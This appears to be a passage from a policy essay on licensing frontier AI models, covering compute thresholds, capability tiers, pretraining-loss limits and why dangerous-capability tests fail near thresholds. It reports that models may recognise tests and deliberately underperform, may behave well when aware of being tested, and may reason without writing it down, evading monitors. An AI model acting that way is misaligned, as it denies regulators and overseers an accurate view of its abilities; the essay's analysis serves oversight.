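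A deadline could reassure developers, but the law has to say what happens if the authority misses it. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity. If the authority misses the deadline for a top-tier model, the developer should be allowed a limited preview at most.

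That capacity may be the hardest thing to provide. The June draft would have raised CAISI's budget to $100 million a year, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought would comfortably cover the forecast costs. A rough calculation supports this if the top tier is small. Suppose half the money pays for 125 reviewers at a full cost of $400,000 each. If developers submit 50 models or major updates a year, each gets about 5,000 hours of review, four times as much as a PMA. With 5,000 submissions, each would get 50 hours, and the authority would be tempted to compare each model with the last one, as the FDA did with devices. A licensing authority can therefore do full reviews only if the law keeps the top tier small.

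Others fear that licensing would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. They might cite Schiff's essay, which describes the biggest AI companies as "clamoring for regulation". Tiers address this concern fairly well because they can exempt smaller companies. If the duties cost $10 million a year, a developer that only just met FRONTIER's threshold of $1 billion in spending over three years would spend about 3% of its yearly AI budget on them. The same duties would take half the budget of a start-up with $20 million. However, an exempt company may one day be able to build a dangerous model.

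The most serious objection is that there is no agreed way to test for catastrophic risks. A supporter of the June draft made this point in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* to argue for private verifiers, saying the government couldn't simply run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) claims private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practice will change.

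These are good reasons to keep tests out of statutes, but weaker reasons to avoid licensing models, because a private verifier without a reliable test can't tell whether a model is safe any better than the government can. Several verifiers might develop better tests by trying different methods, but developers might also shop around for the most lenient verifier. If models need approval, the regulator can allow for poor tests by requiring a wider safety margin, or by licensing a model only for limited use while evidence accumulates. If the law requires no approval, the uncertainty is just as great and the public bears the risk.

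### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose instead that the law should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful models, and decide which companies to cover by a measure such as spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally, and rules that apply to one model at a time can easily miss this.

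This approach does avoid an important kind of drift, because a company's duties to secure its weights, report incidents and assess its models for dangerous abilities continue whether it calls its latest version an update or a new model. Nobody has to choose an earlier model to compare that version with, and a series of small changes can't take the company outside the rules.

The problem returns as soon as the law sets a requirement for a particular model. FRONTIER's July text covers companies but requires them to publish a report for each "substantially modified" model, so the government still has to write a rule about which modifications count.

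A company's safety framework can also weaken through small changes. Under the July text, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change. The yearly audit checks whether the company follows its own framework. A company could therefore weaken the framework slightly each year, justify any significant change, and pass every audit. The July text partly guards against this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework. Very large developers would also have a licensed verifier judge whether their framework was adequate. Without an outside minimum of this kind, each version of a framework would be compared only with the last, which is the same mistake at the company level.

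The rule that decides which companies are covered can also go out of date. FRONTIER counts a company's affiliates, so a developer can't escape by splitting into subsidiaries. But a developer enters the large tier only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where the main duties apply when a developer releases a model or has a serious incident. If it kept a very capable model for its own research, it wouldn't need a safety framework or a yearly audit. Covering companies that meet either test would close that gap but also bring in firms with high revenue and modest AI spending, so a spending test alone would be better.

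Falling costs are harder to deal with. If the cost of developing a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, as compute did in the earlier example, an ability that cost $10 billion would cost about $123 million after four years. Companies already in the top tier would mostly stay there, because the bill counts all their AI spending. A newcomer with the same ability could fall below even the $1 billion threshold.

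The July text requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and to consider more efficient training methods and hardware. But it only allows the Under Secretary to raise them, and the same restriction applies to the compute threshold. If cheaper training made smaller developers dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

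## Using training compute to decide which models enter the regime

A law needs an easy way to exclude the many AI systems that pose no catastrophic risk, whether it covers models or companies. The main laws on advanced AI do this by measuring training compute, and the FRONTIER bill would too.

### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, as noted earlier, and an inspector can check their figure against the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, which can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity. There are 8.64 × 10^6 seconds in 100 days, so the total is

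10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

If the company had declared 5 × 10^24, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for most of that time. A test of dangerous abilities is easier to dispute, because the company can argue that the questions were unfair or the grading was wrong.

A high threshold also spares small developers. In 2024, training a model with 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The paper adds that compute is hard to manipulate and generally tracks performance more closely than the number of weights or dataset size does.

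### What the thresholds count

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the numbers for the European Union, California and New York.

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Enacted |
| California's S.B. 53 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 | Before Congress |

The European Commission can also bring a model below the EU's threshold into the regime if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it, while California's definition excludes all models below its threshold. California legislators considered including some smaller models but dropped the idea to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

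Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which training the law counts. California's total includes fine-tuning, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. The July FRONTIER text, from the US House of Representatives, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered.

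This running total never resets, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. But the total is a poor guide to the effect of small changes. The fine-tune in the earlier example, which could undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, used 6 × 10^19 operations. A developer could run more than 1.6 million such fine-tunes before they added up to 10^26 operations.

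A single compute threshold may not suit every danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) says that many used far less. It also reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

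The FRONTIER text counts reinforcement learning, so if Anthropic had left it out of these totals, some of the models might be above the threshold.

The compute totals apparently include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified this on X, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This report is second-hand, but it fits the Chinese account, which describes the figure as the total for a training run. The total would not include failed experiments, which also use a lot of compute.

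The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, but lowered that estimate after the disclosure. Compute may be easy to verify with access to a company's records, but outsiders' estimates can evidently be off by a factor of several.

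Under California's law, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the training-compute threshold. But its safety framework and transparency reports only have to cover models above that threshold. The law encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models. A Claude model below the threshold could therefore be among the most capable in the world and still be exempt from most of the law's requirements.

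According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Its position deserves some weight because the change would bring more of its own models under the law.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed threshold can come to cover too many models or too few. The law firm Orrick warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more developers will cross the line as computing improves and investment continues, so a law meant for a few rich companies could spread to many others. Better training methods can also put dangerous models below the line, as described earlier. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that California's threshold would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American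 models.

Both can happen at once, but the second is worse. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. It may look ordinary beside the newest models, but it is no safer than the models the legislators had in mind. Covering it takes money and reviewers' time, while missing a dangerous model defeats the purpose of the law. California's legislators seem to have expected this problem. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

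Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If an ability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C ÷ g^t

The time it takes to fall to a threshold T is

t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

The table starts with an ability that needs 10^26 operations and shows how much the result depends on the rate.

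| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to reach the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

At the sixfold annual rate, cutting a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, would offset about 15 months of progress. The legislature would then have to cut it again.

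Nobody knows the rate precisely, and it may vary with model size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. A hypothetical technique might make training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A rate measured on the largest models would exaggerate how quickly their abilities become available to someone with much less compute. Dividing by six is fairly reasonable for a year or two, but after five years the result could be far too low.

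Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Some of that acceleration could come from larger training runs, so it can't be converted directly into a new efficiency rate, but it is still a good reason not to write a constant rate into law.

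The compute needed to reach a specific dangerous capability may fall at a different rate again. For example, the compute needed to give serious help with a biological weapon might fall slowly if progress depends on scarce laboratory data, or suddenly if someone publishes that data.

### Gains that the total mostly misses

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without more pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

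Epoch AI, the research group that runs the public version of the index, found a similar pattern across the industry. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, although the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

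A law can count the operations used for reinforcement learning, but it then gives each one the same weight as an operation in pretraining. If some kinds of training add more ability per operation than others, two models with the same total can differ a lot in what they can do. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the more capable models, but only by covering more of the less capable ones too.

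Compute used when a model is running is harder to deal with, because it comes after training. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Raising the limit on an agent's compute changed how capable it appeared and how difficult a task it could solve. Earlier AISI results, published in March 2026, suggested that modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

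Running a model can take very little compute compared with training it. The earlier model with 100 billion weights took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each fragment of text. If a user runs a thousand copies and each writes a million fragments of reasoning, the total is 2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/30,000 of the training compute. Adding this to the legal total would make almost no difference, and the developer couldn't predict it because customers decide how long to run a model.

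### Who gets to change the number

The quickest general method is to let a regulator change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms or hardware improve. Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures and know more about the subject, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, but their rules are easier to challenge in court than statutes are.

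The rest of the definition must be able to change too. S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the legislation database LegiPlex. But the final bill also limited the definition to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure without the legislature. If compute prices fell by three quarters, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $30 million, and the law would not cover the resulting model, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

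California's current law gives the regulator less power. An earlier version of S.B. 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to send them annual recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anthropic's disclosure therefore came just in time to influence them.

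Even with an annual recommendation, the legislature still has to pass a bill. Suppose the department gathers its evidence in September and reports in January, and legislators pass a bill the following September that takes effect the January after that. By then, 16 months after the department gathered its evidence, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of 11 at the sixfold rate.

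The department's instructions may also make it reluctant to abandon compute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two aims very well, even when it has become a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

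Some members of Congress have proposed a slower method. Under their bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This adds little, since Congress can already change a definition by passing a law.

The other approach is to designate individual models. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers a model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. With designation, regulators don't have to find one compute threshold that is right for every model, and they can catch a model that is unusually dangerous for its compute. But the Commission has to know that a model exists before it can designate it, so designation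 will work better for a popular chatbot than for a model that a company uses only in its own research.

An early version of S.B. 1047 would have adjusted more automatically. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This tied the law to a fixed level of performance, so better algorithms would not have made it obsolete. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and might have guessed wrong. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with the $100 million condition, which was meant to avoid covering too many models rather than too few.

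A regulator should be able to raise or lower the threshold and designate individual models below it. It would also help if crossing the threshold triggered only light duties, such as notifying the authority and submitting the model for testing, so that developers whose models aren't dangerous would face little burden.

### The case for a threshold that can only rise

The July FRONTIER text goes against this because the regulator can only raise its thresholds. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and there are sensible reasons to limit it. A start-up could plan knowing that only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. As compute becomes cheaper, a higher threshold would also keep the number of covered companies manageable. And if models just above 10^26 turned out to be harmless, the regulator could stop spending time on them.

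The same part of the bill tells the regulator to set each threshold at the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, but if the evidence pointed to 10^25, the regulator could only leave the threshold at 10^26 or raise it. A mistaken increase could also be permanent, because the bill provides no clear way to reverse one. If the compute required for an ability fell sixfold a year, it would fall 36-fold in the two years allowed between reviews.

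Anthropic's disclosure makes the restriction harder to defend, because a threshold of 10^26 is already too high to cover some frontier models. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision keeps the restriction. Congress could find a better way to protect small developers by letting the regulator lower the threshold as far as a fixed minimum, such as 10^24, and requiring a new law to go below that. The July text already delays any change for at least 180 days, which would give newly covered companies time to prepare.

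Congress could also schedule reductions in advance, so that the threshold fell each year unless the regulator stopped it. But a sixfold cut every year would lower it from 10^26 operations to about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years. At the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, training a model with that much compute would cost about $13,000. A hobbyist could afford that, so the threshold would no longer exempt small developers, and the regulator would need another way to decide which models were dangerous.

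## Defining tiers by what a model can do

The authority can use training compute to identify which models to examine more closely. To decide how much evidence and protection a model needs, it has to test the model's abilities and compare the results with a written definition of each tier. AI companies have been writing such definitions for themselves since 2023, and legislators can use these as a starting point.

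### What a capability tier has to specify

A tier's definition has to name a harm and the kind of person the model would help to cause it. "Dangerous in biology" is too vague to use, because two honest testers could disagree about whether a model belonged in the tier. The kind of person matters because a model that teaches a student a great deal may be no use to a state weapons programme, which already employs experts. The definition also has to specify how much help counts, compared with what that person could do without the model, since libraries and search engines also provide information about biology. It also needs a test, a margin for error and a list of duties.

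The sample tier below has all of these parts. Its numbers are invented, and specialists in biological weapons would have to set the real ones.

| Part | Sample tier: help with biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Harm | An attack with a known biological agent that could kill more than 50 people |
| Person helped | Someone with an undergraduate science degree but no experience of dangerous microbes |
| Amount of help | The model raises the share of such people who complete the test tasks by at least 20 percentage points, compared with people who have internet search but no AI model |
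| Test | A supervised trial using harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills |
| Margin | The tier applies unless the upper end of the trial's 95% confidence interval is below 15 points |
| Duties | Full review, approval before wide internal use and before release, safeguards that outside testers have tried to defeat, and strong protection of the weights against theft |

For the trial, testers should turn off the model's refusals, because a little fine-tuning can remove them. They should also give the model good tools and plenty of time to reason. The comparison group uses no AI model, so the threshold stays the same however many capable models are already on sale.

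### How three companies define a crossing

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The table shows how three of them defined their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in December 2025. (Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.)

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model can do | Compared with |
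|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
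| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Add expected harm on a severe scale in set scenarios | A world without generative AI |

The three companies attach duties in similar ways. Anthropic's policy paired each threshold with required safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability and while it develops one with Critical capability. DeepMind defines its "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route if nobody took precautions.

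OpenAI's 2021 baseline is the best feature of these definitions, because new releases can't change it. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might fall below it just because a competitor had released something similar.

None of the three puts a number on "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" in these definitions. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI's policy relies much more on numerical benchmarks. Flexibility is reasonable in a company's own policy, but in a licensing system it would leave the refusal of a licence open to challenge in court.

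All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group also approves the descriptions of possible harm that the thresholds are based on.

A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it replaced the version in the table. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, on the grounds that competitors would carry on regardless. An insider's defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and welcomes the new risk reports and the move toward external review. Both could be right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) both assesses its models' risks and lists changes to two thresholds, for automated AI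 research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Even if both changes were improvements, a licensing authority shouldn't let the applicant change the thresholds.

The law currently does little to prevent this. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them set their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. That last condition is worth copying because once every new model falls in the top tier, the tiers no longer distinguish between them.

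### Three ways to measure ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests directly for a specified harmful ability. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, it tested how much the model helped novices, whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered a public set of biology questions. Tests like these come closest to measuring what a tier is meant to control, but they are slow to build and can detect only abilities that somebody thought to test for.

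A general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model one overall score. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. By one estimate, the best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers about five months of progress. An index can help identify a model that is unusually capable overall, but it can't show that a model is dangerous in biology, since better programming skills would also raise the score.

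Developers can calculate pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. If the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for n fragments, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better on both measures. Loss does not directly measure weapons-related abilities, but a developer can calculate it early. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently argued publicly about it.

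### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use the measure in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for common standards was more urgent. Cotra and Denain explain that the data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

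According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues that one number captures a broad range of abilities and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as scores on ordinary tests do. The developer may also be able to use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for yet, before starting reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until a concrete milestone showed that people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

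That could be soon. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. The loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, according to Cotra and Denain. If that continued, OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

Pachocki also named four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular danger, they don't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

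The comparison problem is the easiest to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per fragment. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a page, but one splits it into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,300. If the first has an average loss of 1.0 per fragment, the second has an average of 0.77. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters on the page removes the difference, provided both companies use the same page.

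### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's losses, which fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. These numbers can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the two companies use different data and units. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

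Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

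Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight models overall. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress.

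Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily game the measure. A company could make its model's loss look worse, without making the finished product worse, by changing how it ends pretraining or adding a second training objective. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would catch that but might miss a subtler version.

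A high loss does a company almost no harm, because customers don't choose a model by its loss. Kaplan thinks an index of finished models is harder to game, since a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it. That is a little optimistic, because a company could submit its product for testing with weak tools and little time to reason, which would lower the score without changing the product.

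The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone might push companies to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, which would be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for this stage, and if one rewards the wrong behaviour, more training strengthens that behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

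As further evidence, Kaplan gave misbehaviour scores for four models that went through this later training together. The scores improved steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak support, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved well because it was the most aware that it was being tested.

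Lower losses also carry a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower losses can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor them to improve as well, and thinks unrestricted reinforcement learning is the greater danger.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but companies would also track an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. They would need to see unreleased models, since Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

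Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because they want AI progress to slow down and think an imperfect limit would help. But they warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once if it were lifted. In a tiered regime, a model might then jump past a whole tier in one release.

Unlike a slowdown, a licence has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". An authority could therefore treat a low loss as a reason to test a model, but it should never skip testing because the loss is high.

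### How tests fail near a threshold

Even direct tests are least reliable where a regulator most needs them. METR, a nonprofit, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a tier had started at 40 hours, a regulator could not have determined from this estimate whether the model belonged in it.

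The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to show where its ability ended. One of METR's researchers said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Harder tasks would help, but METR has to pay people to do them first. At its minimum rate of $50 an hour, a 160-hour task costs $8,000 for each person who tries it. A government could easily afford that, but it would have more trouble finding experienced programmers who can spare a month.

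Multiple-choice tests fail differently, because their scores bunch together near the top. About 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Lee notes that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them may be noise.

METR's next major update, in November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, concluded that AI is quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models are still weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated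 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Testers can grade coding tasks automatically, but fewer of those tasks are still hard for models. Open-ended tasks still separate models from people, but they need human judges, who disagree about the answers.

Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. More computation can reveal abilities that a short test misses, as AISI found with agents. In Kaplan's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. The three-point difference therefore doesn't show which model is more capable. Only seven of the twelve company policies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

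Models that recognise a test may also deliberately underperform. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and Pachocki expects this to increase as losses fall.

Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is. A model can fail a task because it had poor tools or too little time, or because it failed on purpose, but it can't design a working experiment by accident. A clear success is therefore much stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. The main exception is when the model saw the questions during training. A margin for error should allow mostly for ability the tests missed.

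### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Such a speedup matters because a company whose models accelerate its own research may soon have far more dangerous models.

METR had access to private data when it examined Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

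METR also estimated that progress had reached about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

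Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe the issue to investors. Zinner (2026) compares the documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In an earlier filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the safety document for its new model, Mythos 5.2, it said that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what current models had shown.

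At the end of the month the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams.

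Acting on a forecast was sensible, because proof would have come only after the acceleration had happened. But Anthropic itself chose the threshold, judged the evidence and decided on the response, and METR's review suggests the July models might have justified action months earlier. The case also shows a limit of tiers based on models. The threshold describes the pace of a whole company's research, so no test of a single model could show whether it had been crossed, and a licensing law would have to apply it to the developer.

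### The safety margin and the burden of proof

When a result is unclear, either the developer or the authority must carry the burden of proof. If the developer carries it, the model goes into the higher tier unless the evidence shows that it belongs in the lower one; if the authority does, the default is the lower tier.

The sample tier shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 people attempt the tasks without the model and 10% succeed, while 20% of another 100 succeed with it. The model has raised success by 10 points. The 95% interval is

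10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) × 100 = 10 ± 9.8

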